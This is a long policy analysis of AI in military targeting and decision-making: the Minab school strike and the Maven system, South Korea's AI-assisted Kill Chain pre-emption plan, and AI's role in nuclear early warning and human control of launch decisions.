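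The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, but its age cannot fully explain why people missed the school. If Iran converted the building more than a decade ago, a photograph from 2019 would already have shown a school, and one analyst did recognise it that year. The people who missed it were probably looking at an image with a military label. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a reviewer with outdated information who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

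Officers at Central Command then used outdated DIA data to turn the entry into coordinates, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The no-strike list should have stopped them. But Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that everyone there knew the list was out of date, and Defense Secretary Hegseth later cut the office that was updating it.

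Maven's role is the least certain part of the sequence. Bloomberg reported that the system recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether a vision model identified the building in an image or the system drew on the existing entry. The second seems more likely. Albergotti writes that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and this site had been on file for years.

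People had one more chance to notice a problem. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something seems wrong, can ask for a computer-vision check that compares images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one in this case. This is a weak safeguard, because the software that might have spotted the new walls would run only if a person was already suspicious.

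It is also unclear whether Central Command requested vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said the military had let targeting decline as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

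A commander approved the target, and the missiles hit it. The UN investigators concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", as AP reported in The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). They ruled out a stray missile and spillover damage from an attack on the base.

A Reuters story published by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), does not fit this sequence easily. It says the UN report found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. AP's account of the same report mentions no commander. If Reuters is right, somebody had recent information about the compound, and the failure involved more than an old database entry. Intelligence about one man's whereabouts would also have given reviewers a reason to look at the site again shortly before the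 strike.

### What part did AI play?

Albergotti's article, published by Semafor on 18 March, makes the strongest case that people were to blame. Former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign said that analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images. An internet search would have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. On this account, AI would more likely have prevented the strike than caused it.

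Much of that account, though, describes what usually happens. The site "would have been" a deliberate target, and it was "likely" on a list compiled over decades. Even if the sources describe normal practice correctly, this target may have been handled differently. The article also came out less than three weeks after the strike, when the formal inquiry had barely begun.

Officials familiar with that inquiry later gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. According to Chennamkulath's summary, investigators found outdated intelligence and a wrong classification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. These officials could draw on six more months of evidence, but they too were anonymous, and readers cannot check how much weight the investigators gave each failure.

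Pentagon officials respond that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab, but he had no announced role in the inquiry.

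These statements can all be true, since an analyst can fail to update a record, software can turn that record into a recommendation, and a commander can approve it. The officials' denial applies to every target in the war, so it does not show whether the recommendation made this mistake harder to catch. A doubtful old entry may look more trustworthy in a current, ranked list beside targets that the system has just detected. If the screen did not show when an analyst had last confirmed the entry, the reviewer would have had to search for the date.

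The disagreement matters mainly because the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause was careless people working with poor records, it makes sense to have software do more of the checking. If reviewers were trusting the software too much, another automated check may make them even less likely to look for themselves. If the commander's decision is what counts, as the officials say, the government should be able to identify who approved the target and what that person had been shown. It has not done so publicly.

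An earlier mistake suggests that this kind of error can happen without AI or haste. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the building as a target in the belief that it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at its old address, and an intelligence officer who doubted the target was unable to stop the strike. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the building was the only target the agency had nominated in that war. The mistake passed every review even though there was no need to process a thousand other targets that day.

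Maven may nonetheless have made the Minab strike more likely by increasing the number of targets that commanders could hit. If it allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day, as CSIS wrote, planners without it would have had to leave out nine targets in ten, and an old entry in Minab might have been among them. But they might have kept it, because the Guard's base was near the Strait of Hormuz, which the Americans badly wanted to keep open. The Pentagon could settle this by disclosing where the site ranked among its targets.

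The Duke post stresses that US forces struck more than 13,660 targets and that attention has focused on one of them. If Minab were the only mistake, the error rate would be low, about 0.007%, but nobody has published an audit that would show whether there were others. Minab made the news because the building was full of children. A missile that hit a disused depot or an empty clinic because of an equally old entry might never have been reported.

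### The changes to Maven

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help an analyst judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedure for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

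These are sensible responses to what went wrong. A check that runs on every target can catch errors even when nobody is suspicious, and a comparison with public maps or business listings would probably have flagged the school. Some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted such a comparison with services like Google Maps.

Such a check would still leave people with a good deal of work. Suppose planners have 10,000 entries, of which 1% are out of date. If the software flags 90% of the bad entries and 5% of the sound ones, analysts will receive 585 flags:

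(100 × 0.90) + (9,900 × 0.05) = 90 + 495 = 585.

Only about 15% of the flags would be right, and ten bad entries would pass unflagged. At 20 minutes per flag, 20 analysts could check all 585 in just under ten hours. These figures are invented, but the effort would be small for a military that spent weeks moving ships and aircraft into place before attacking. The greater danger is that analysts who have dismissed dozens of false flags in a row will dismiss the next one too, even if it is correct.

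Maven draws on the official intelligence databases but cannot correct them. When it flags a building as a school, Central Command can drop the target, but the building remains listed as a military site in MIDB until someone with the authority to edit the entry changes it. Another headquarters could retrieve the same entry next year, perhaps through software that has no such check. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so another analyst's note could be lost in the same way as the one from 2019.

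If Maven could edit the database, it could misread an image and delete the entry for a real missile site, and the error would affect every other user. Iran would also have an incentive to list its bases online as schools or clinics if a listing were enough to get them removed. Requiring a person to confirm each correction is reasonable, but someone must then be responsible for acting on the flags promptly. Neither the Pentagon nor the DIA has said publicly who that is or how long a correction takes.

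### The inquiries

A US official told AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but took longer to verify Iran's claim that the building was a school. On 5 March Reuters reported that a preliminary internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead a formal inquiry. In mid-March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth, asking how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate Minab as a war crime.

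On 19 May Admiral Cooper of Central Command told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike. This is the closest any senior official has come to an admission. President Trump's statements have varied. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Around the end of the month he told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible.

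By then investigators had done most of their work. An outsider led the inquiry, which gave it some independence, but Central Command had commissioned it and was now reviewing its findings about Central Command's own officers. In July CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. Hegseth has promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". It was still unpublished in late October, the date of the latest available reports.

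The Duke post argues that the complexity of the case justifies the delay. Tracing an entry through several agencies and at least two computer systems could take months, but accepting responsibility need not take that long. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted the mistake and gave details in less than a month.

In September the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. No other official body has gone as far. The mission said American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It interviewed 73 people for a wider report on abuses in Iran, and studied satellite images,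 photographs and video. The US government did not answer its requests for information. The mission also accused the authorities in Tehran of committing crimes against humanity, with Iranians as the victims.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that breaching the duty to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. The mission treated the failure to verify the target as such evidence, calling it "beyond mere negligence" and saying that those who directed the strike knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

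Its forces' failure to check may be enough for a finding that the United States broke its obligations, but a criminal conviction requires a particular person with a guilty state of mind. That is hard to show when knowledge was scattered across several agencies. One analyst knew that the building was a school, and other officials knew that the databases and the no-strike list were unreliable. The US official who spoke to AP said that the people developing the target did not know it was a school, and the commander who approved it may not have known any of this.

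Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author regards the war as an act of aggression and has no doubt that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes in it. The word "indiscriminate" fits this strike awkwardly because it usually describes attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole town. These missiles were aimed at one building that the attackers apparently took for a military one. The mission can reply that a school is not a military objective, whatever the attackers believed, but its case would then depend even more on recklessness, and courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

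Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so a prosecution there is unlikely. The mission called on both governments to pay full reparations to victims, but its findings are not binding. There has been no public report of American payments to the families in Minab or of discipline against anyone involved in the strike.

The United States disciplined personnel after two earlier mistaken strikes. After it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Within seven months, Central Command published a redacted version of its investigation and announced that it had disciplined 16 people. It also said that the attack was not a war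 crime, because the crew had not known that the building was a hospital.

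## South Korea's plan to strike North Korean missiles first

South Korea has publicly planned for a pre-emptive strike on North Korea for more than a decade. It has no nuclear weapons, and its capital is less than 50 kilometres from the border. The defence ministry announced the plan around the time of North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013, and called it Kill Chain, after the general military term. After the fifth test, in September 2016, the ministry combined Kill Chain with missile defence and retaliation in what Koreans call the three-axis system (Shahnawaz, 2025, *South Korea's Three-Axis Defence System*).

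Under Kill Chain, South Korea would destroy missiles and launchers in the North once it had confirmed signs of an imminent launch. Korea Air and Missile Defense would intercept any missiles that were still launched. Janes, a defence publisher, lists interceptors that work at 50 to 60 kilometres, at about 40 kilometres and below 5 kilometres. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would then attack the North's leadership, including Kim Jong Un, according to *South Korea’s Revitalized “Three-Axis” System*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The most powerful missile for such an attack, the Hyunmoo-V, appeared at a parade in October 2024, according to Naval News's *South Korea’s Hyunmoo-V Ballistic Missile and Joint Strike Ship*.

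President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in 2025 and favours talks with the North, has kept the system and increased its funding. The defence ministry allocated 8.8 trillion won (about $5.8 billion) to it for 2026, 21.3% more than the year before, according to *Defense Ministry touts 'people's military' vision as KF-21 milestone, OPCON transfer loom* (Yoon Ho, 2026).

### Thirty minutes from detection to strike

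The ministry wants to detect, identify, decide and strike in less than 30 minutes, according to CFR. In early briefings, officials allotted one minute to detecting a launcher, one to identifying it, three to deciding and 25 to carrying out the strike.

When a sensor detects, for example, a long vehicle leaving a tunnel, analysts must establish that it is a launcher carrying a missile and not a decoy. The decision to strike is harder because a launcher preparing for a test looks much like one preparing for war. North Korea fired dozens of ballistic missiles in 2022 alone, all of them tests. Commanders therefore need evidence of intent, which a photograph of one vehicle seldom provides. Finally, staff match a weapon to the launcher, load the launcher's coordinates and fire.

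Half an hour was a reasonable goal against older liquid-fuelled missiles, since crews might spend an hour fuelling one in the open. A solid-fuel missile arrives already fuelled, so its launcher can drive out of a tunnel, fire and leave, perhaps within ten minutes. North Korea has tested solid-fuel short-range missiles since 2019, and in August 2024 it displayed 250 new launchers that it said were for the front line. It has also fired missiles from a train and from underwater in a reservoir.

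If a launcher stayed in the open for ten minutes, South Korea's original schedule would use up five of them before anyone gave an order. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour could cover only 75 kilometres in the other five. A ballistic missile could go much further, but it would have to be ready to fire, because almost none of the 25 minutes scheduled after the order would be left for planning. Any further saving has to come from the first five minutes, most of which are for people to decide whether to strike.

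In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Choi (2026), a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, describes planners' efforts to develop AI software that identifies and tracks targets for Kill Chain, to shorten decision time and reduce errors. Kwak Ki-ho, the head of the state's defence AI research institute, told an industry forum in July 2026 that the outcome of future wars would depend on how fast armed forces connect data and make judgements, according to a Korean report by Jeong (2026).

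Faster analysis helps only if a sensor observes the launcher while it is outside. South Korea has five reconnaissance satellites, the last launched in November 2025, and officials say they can together observe a site about every two hours. If the passes are evenly spaced and a launcher comes out at a random moment for ten minutes, the chance that a satellite passes during that time is 10/120, or about 8%. If the launcher stays out for an hour to fuel, the chance is 50%. The government also plans a constellation of small satellites to cut the gap to about 30 minutes, which would raise the chance of observing a ten-minute appearance to 33%. Drones and American reconnaissance aircraft fill some of the gaps, and South Korea depended heavily on the American aircraft before it had its own satellites.

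### What is in service and what is planned

South Korea's Strategic Command, set up in October 2024, brings the three axes together. Lee's *South Korea to create new command that would control strategic weapons* cites a retired air defence commander, who said that one commander could then run offensive and defensive operations from the same coherent information. This is efficient, but one false warning could reach both the officers who fire interceptors and those who fire at North Korea.

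South Korea's military AI is much less advanced than its satellites or the command. In its plan *Defense Innovation 4.0*, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense promised an "intelligent 3K Defense", including an "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system". Most of the dates Choi gives for AI tools are still in the future.

| Part of the plan | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five reconnaissance satellites | In orbit |
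| Strategic Command | Operating since October 2024 |
| AI that analyses surveillance footage along the border and coast | In use |
| AI command system from the manufacturer LIG Nex1 | Company target of 2027 |
| "AI Staff Officer" model | Ministry target of 2028 |
| AI analysis and decision support in the US–Korean command system | Target of 2029 |
| AI identification of launchers for Kill Chain | Announced aim, no public date |

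The border software does sentry work and does not search for missiles. The ministry's 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving was 142.7 billion won, four times the 2025 amount but equal to only 1.6% of spending on the three axes.

Choi Ran (2026), in a Korean article on AI command systems, reports that LIG Nex1, now called LIG D&A, said its command software had cut the time from detection to engagement to a tenth. The company had demonstrated the software with four uncrewed boats in simulated sea battles, which reveals little about how it would perform against a truck-mounted missile in a mountain valley. The internet company Naver and the telecoms company SK Telecom are also competing for defence work, since security and data-sovereignty concerns limit the use of foreign AI, Yoo (2026) reported in Korean in December. The first of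 five planned defence AI centres opened in October, but it trains robots for jobs such as clearing mines, Jhoo (2026) reports in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*.

Little public information exists about AI in Kill Chain. Yang's *Contents of the National Defense Strategy Book* notes that the Defense Strategy that covers the three axes is classified. Officials have not disclosed whether software already ranks North Korean launchers or recommends strikes, and they have published no error rates. South Korea may have more AI in use than it has disclosed, but the announced dates suggest that people still do most of this work.

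### Whether it would work

An article in The Diplomat (2023) argues that North Korea's arsenal has become too varied and too hard to destroy for pre-emption and missile defence to be credible, and that South Korea should put its effort into retaliation. A simple calculation shows how demanding the first two axes are. Suppose North Korea prepares to fire 20 nuclear missiles. Kill Chain destroys each one before launch with probability k, and missile defence stops 80% of those that fly. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is

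(1 − 0.2 × (1 − k))²⁰.

| Share destroyed before launch | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 90% | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but they support both sides of the argument. If an attack really is coming, Kill Chain would help a great deal, but only if it were very good. Even then, at least one nuclear warhead would hit South Korea in one attack out of three. With satellites that miss most ten-minute appearances, 90% looks out of reach unless other sensors do far better. The assumed 80% may also be too high, since CFR warns that interceptors may struggle with the North's manoeuvring hypersonic missile.

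Supporters can answer that Kill Chain does not have to be perfect to deter. If Kim cannot tell which of his missiles would survive, he cannot plan a limited attack with confidence. South Korea also still has an advantage. Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul told parliament in November that the South leads in conventional forces but that the North is closing the gap in science and technology (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).

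### Why each side might hurry

Kill Chain could deter Kim from attacking, because he has little to gain if he believes that South Korea would destroy his missiles on the ground and then kill him. The same belief becomes dangerous once he fears that South Korea is about to strike, because it gives him a reason to fire his missiles before South Korea could destroy them.

North Korea responded in September 2022 with a law that allows nuclear use if the leadership judges that an attack on the country's leaders or nuclear command is approaching, even a non-nuclear one. If an attack endangers the command system, the law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The first provision matters for Kill Chain because South Korean preparations might look like an approaching attack. The second responds to the threat to kill Kim by ensuring that his death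 would not stop the launch.

In a crisis, the North would probably move launchers out of their bases to protect them. From above, that looks like preparation to fire. As South Korea's sensors and software improve, they will detect more of these movements and send more warnings to commanders who have only minutes to act. If South Korea then readies its own missiles and stealth fighters, North Korea has to judge whether that is a precaution or the start of an attack. It has poor radar and few satellites, though in 2025 state media showed Kim inspecting an early-warning aircraft. Better warning would let the North react sooner, leaving the South less time.

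In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two sides that do not want a war can still end up in one if each suspects that the other may be about to strike because of the same suspicion.

Choi argues that North Korea may escalate prematurely if it believes the AI-based system could find and destroy its arsenal. This danger depends on what Kim believes, so announcing the system could create the danger before the software works. Choi also warns that even a limited attack on one hub of a networked command system could look like an attempt to cripple the whole military and provoke a much larger response.

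The government replies that Kill Chain is self-defence, to be used only after confirming signs of an attack, as The Asia Business Daily described it in 2022. On this view, North Korea can avoid being struck by not preparing an attack. Officials also expect AI to reduce mistakes, and Choi agrees that accurate monitoring of the border could prevent some false alerts. In August 2025, Lee promised to respect the North's political system and not to seek unification by absorption.

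That reply would be convincing if Pyongyang could see what counts as confirmation and believed the promise, but it has shown little sign of either. In April 2022, after South Korea's defence minister spoke of precision strikes on launch sites, Kim's sister Kim Yo Jong threatened a nuclear response. In October 2026 a senior presidential official said the North had rejected an offer of military talks (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*). Still, North Korea has not launched early in the thirteen years since the South announced Kill Chain. This is some evidence that the danger is not acute, although for most of that time South Korea lacked the satellites to make Kill Chain a serious threat.

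If South Korea relied on retaliation alone, as The Diplomat recommends, it could wait until missiles had landed and would not have to act on an uncertain warning. This would ease only part of the problem, because a missile that can kill Kim in retaliation can also kill him in a first strike, and he cannot be sure which South Korea intends.

### Who may order a strike

As commander-in-chief, the president would normally send an order through the defence minister and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the Strategic Command. The constitution renounces aggressive war and requires parliament's consent to a declaration of war. It does not expressly require consent to a strike that the government calls self-defence, and the 30-minute schedule would leave no time for a vote. Bahk reports that, by contrast, the government would need parliamentary approval to extend the operating area of a naval unit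 near the Strait of Hormuz.

It is not publicly known whether a president has delegated the decision to strike first in advance. Three minutes might not be enough to reach the president, let alone explain the evidence. South Korea also has recent reason to worry about a president's control of the army. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a special prosecutor later charged him with sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for it, which he denied. Parliament has since strengthened its check on martial law but has made no comparable public change for pre-emptive strikes.

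The United States has a large say in practice over whether South Korea strikes first. South Korea has controlled its own forces in peacetime since 1994, but in wartime an American general would command most of them through the Combined Forces Command. A Kill Chain strike would come at the boundary between peacetime and wartime command. Seoul could order it, but might depend on American intelligence for the warning and would need American help in any war that followed. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong island in 2010, Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, thought South Korea's plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive. He wrote in his memoirs that American leaders spent days on the phone trying to calm their South Korean counterparts.

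South Korea wants wartime control before Lee's term ends in 2030. A Korean general would then lead the combined command, with an American deputy. The allies must first agree that South Korea has met three conditions, including the ability to lead combined operations, as Bahk (2026) explains in *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec*. Washington has reservations about speeding up the transfer, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US agree to hold key defense talks after midterm elections* (2026). By the end of October, the two militaries had finished assessing the future command but had not agreed on a target year, and they had postponed their annual meeting until early 2027. The transfer also adds to the demand for AI, because the command system due in 2029 is meant to help Korean officers lead combined operations.

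### The law on the strike and on the software

South Korea considers it lawful to strike first when an attack is imminent, which depends on a disputed reading of self-defence. CFR adds that staff would have little time to judge what response is proportionate. It also argues that killing North Korea's leadership would be unlawful because party officials do not bear arms. But Kim commands the armed forces and would probably be a lawful target in a war. The argument is stronger against attacks on civilian officials, or attacks that would kill many people living near a bunker in Pyongyang.

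Domestic rules on the software are weaker. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 but excludes defence. That month, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate act on the safe and responsible use of defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The plan was to pass it by mid-year, but in September the ministry was apparently still preparing the legal framework (Oh, 2026, in Korean). South Korea has endorsed voluntary international principles, including those of the REAIM summits on military AI. No publicly known Korean guideline sets a minimum time for human review or specifies what evidence a recommendation to strike must include.

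Unlike the United States and Israel, South Korea has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it is bound by treaty to verify targets and review new weapons. Its procurement policy may make the review duty harder to meet. The government's AI action plan of February 2026 notes that AI advances in cycles of three to six months, while buying a conventional weapon takes ten years or more. The plan calls for much faster purchases. If the military replaced its targeting model in every cycle, lawyers and testers would have to repeat the review two to four times a year.

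## Nuclear early warning and human control of launch

South Korea's first Kill Chain schedule allowed three minutes to decide whether to fire conventional missiles. An American or Russian president warned of incoming nuclear missiles might have about ten minutes, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The nuclear powers have faced this problem since the 1960s, and several well-documented false alarms show fairly precisely what people did that software might one day do instead.

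### From a flash of heat to the president

The United States watches for launches with infrared satellites, which usually detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute. The engines burn out after three to five minutes, and the warheads then coast through space, where they are much harder to see in infrared. The military therefore relies on large radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England to track them. These radars cannot see over the horizon, so they may not detect a missile from central Russia until ten minutes or more after launch.

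The military wants evidence from both infrared satellites and radar before it treats an attack as confirmed, a practice it calls dual phenomenology. Something that causes a false alarm in one type of sensor should not cause one in the other. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket to an infrared satellite but gives no radar echo. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported a missile attack when it picked up echoes from the rising moon, which would not look like a launch to an infrared satellite.

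Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, have a few minutes to judge how confident they are that North America is under attack. They do this in a conference call with other command centres. During the Cold War there were three levels of call. Duty officers held a missile display conference to discuss an odd signal, senior commanders joined for a threat assessment conference, and the president joined for a missile attack conference. Today's details are classified, but the sequence is probably similar.

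A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose that detection takes about two minutes, assessment three, and finding and briefing the president five. Sending the order, launching the American missiles and getting them clear of their silos might take another ten. That leaves the president about ten minutes to decide, and radars may only just be starting to confirm the attack when those ten minutes begin. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, so on these assumptions time would run out before the president had decided.

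The pressure to decide quickly comes from launch on warning, the practice of firing before the enemy's warheads land. It is meant to save missiles in silos, whose locations the enemy knows. A US president can also wait, because American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response once Moscow has reliable information that ballistic missiles are flying towards Russia or its allies. China also seems to be moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces describes infrared satellites that can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

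### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computer. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without President Carter. The officers were able to contact the crews who ran the satellites and radars without going through that computer. Those crews had seen nothing, which allowed the officers to establish within about six minutes that there was no attack.

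On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and NORAD said its sensors showed no launches. The screens at different command centres also did not match, which revealed that the alarm was false. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip that had been putting stray digits into routine messages that should have reported zero missiles.

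The Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, depended more on one man's judgement. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he had been far from certain, but that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles and distrusted the system, which had gone into service too early. Ground radars never confirmed the launches, and investigators blamed the warning on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

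Much of this story rests on Petrov's own account. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. If he is right, the requirement for radar confirmation would have been a second barrier to launch, though Petrov's report meant it was not tested.

In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that 147 alarms in 18 months, about one every four days, had been serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. Officers quickly ruled out an attack in most cases, so crews had frequent practice in doubting what their screens showed.

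### Where AI comes in

Software can play three very different roles in this system. It can detect missiles, for example by distinguishing their infrared signals from those of gas flares and sunlight. It can advise by combining sensor data, estimating how likely an attack is and setting out possible responses. It could also launch weapons by sending a valid order that no person had approved. Detection has been partly automatic for decades, mostly without anything engineers would now call AI.

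American officials want more AI for detection and advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself, and he told Congress much the same in March 2025. The command has not said which AI tools, if any, already contribute to missile warning. Some of the more ambitious ideas involve using AI before a launch. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, described experiments with software that detected changes, such as extra cars in a military car park, and might give leaders days of warning.

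Russia's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, comes closest to automatic launch, though the Soviet Union built it before modern AI. It is meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike kills the leadership. Former Soviet officers have said that the leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. Soviet planners considered a version without the crew and rejected it. Russian officials have mostly discussed using AI in the nuclear forces to guard missile bases.

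China has long called for humans to control weapons, but its government has published almost nothing about the software in its own nuclear command. China's armed forces have the strongest reason of the three to buy new tools, since they are building a warning system nearly from scratch. There is no public evidence that any of these countries lets software decide to launch.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, argued in 2025 that the danger extends beyond automated launch to AI that advises leaders or helps conventional forces find the other side's missiles, because these uses could also push a crisis towards nuclear war.

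### Is a human at the launch decision enough?

The usual answer to worries about AI and nuclear weapons is that a person will always decide whether to launch. This is a good rule, because a false alarm in a fully automatic system could start a war by itself. But in 1979, 1980 and 1983, no president or general secretary had to reject the false warning, because early-warning staff several steps below anyone who could order a launch had already stopped it. A government could automate all of those staff jobs and still truthfully say that a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

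The president comes last in the process and has the least chance of spotting an error. Petrov knew how new his system was, and the Americans could telephone a radar station to check. A president woken at night gets a summary and has ten minutes to decide. If software has merged the reports into one assessment of "attack, 95%", the president can ask whether it is right, but the people on the call may have no information beyond that software's output.

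Merging sensor data can also weaken the evidence in a way that is hard to see. Suppose that an infrared satellite system and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,740 years. But if software uses each satellite alert to point the radar, and accepts fainter echoes from that part of the sky, the radar might wrongly confirm one false satellite alert in ten. A false double alarm would then occur about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Officers would still see two kinds of sensor agree, and would have no obvious reason to trust that agreement less than before.

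Better detection could stop a false alarm before it reaches the president. A model trained on enough images of sunlit clouds might well have rejected the signals that Petrov saw. Machine learning is also better suited to detecting missiles than to detecting attacks, which are too rare to learn from. Satellites regularly observe real launches in tests, space missions and wars, so engineers can measure how well a model recognises a rocket. Faster processing might also give the president a few more minutes to decide.

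The reply is strongest when the question is whether an object is a missile, and much weaker when it is whether the country is under nuclear attack, because there are no examples of such an attack. Better image recognition would not have prevented the false alarms caused by test data in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980, since the sensors were working properly both times. The remedies were ordinary engineering measures: a separate site for testing software, and error checks on the messages.

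This suggests using AI mainly to question warnings of attack. A separate program could compare each warning with the raw sensor data, look for known causes of error and tell the crew when something does not fit. It could not raise the alert level. It might sometimes cast doubt on a real attack. The United States can accept some of that risk because its submarines could still retaliate, but a country with most of its warheads in silos or on vulnerable launchers has more to lose from waiting.

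Keeping the warning pictures separate also matters. After October 2023, Israeli investigators wanted a single authority with the full picture, but in 1980 a single consistent picture might have made the alarm worse. Combining reports helps an army that is overlooking an attack, but a nuclear force that already expects a warning needs some people watching a separate display.

VanHerck's days of notice would help if leaders used them to telephone the other side or send bombers to safer airfields, but a government that believed in destroying threats early could take the warning as a reason to strike first. A warning that comes before any missile has flown is a prediction about intentions, which satellites and radars cannot confirm the way they confirm a launch.

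### What governments have promised

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained the broadest American promise. As quoted by techyes, it committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" at every step essential to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would plausibly cover the warning crews. But this was executive branch policy, which a later administration can drop without asking Congress.

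Congress put a narrower version into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision, but not the information on which the president decides. The section is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, so it would be difficult to enforce in court.

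Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so China's agreement is not in dispute. It was a political statement that did not define control and included no way to check compliance. Verification would be very hard because neither side would let the other inspect its command software.

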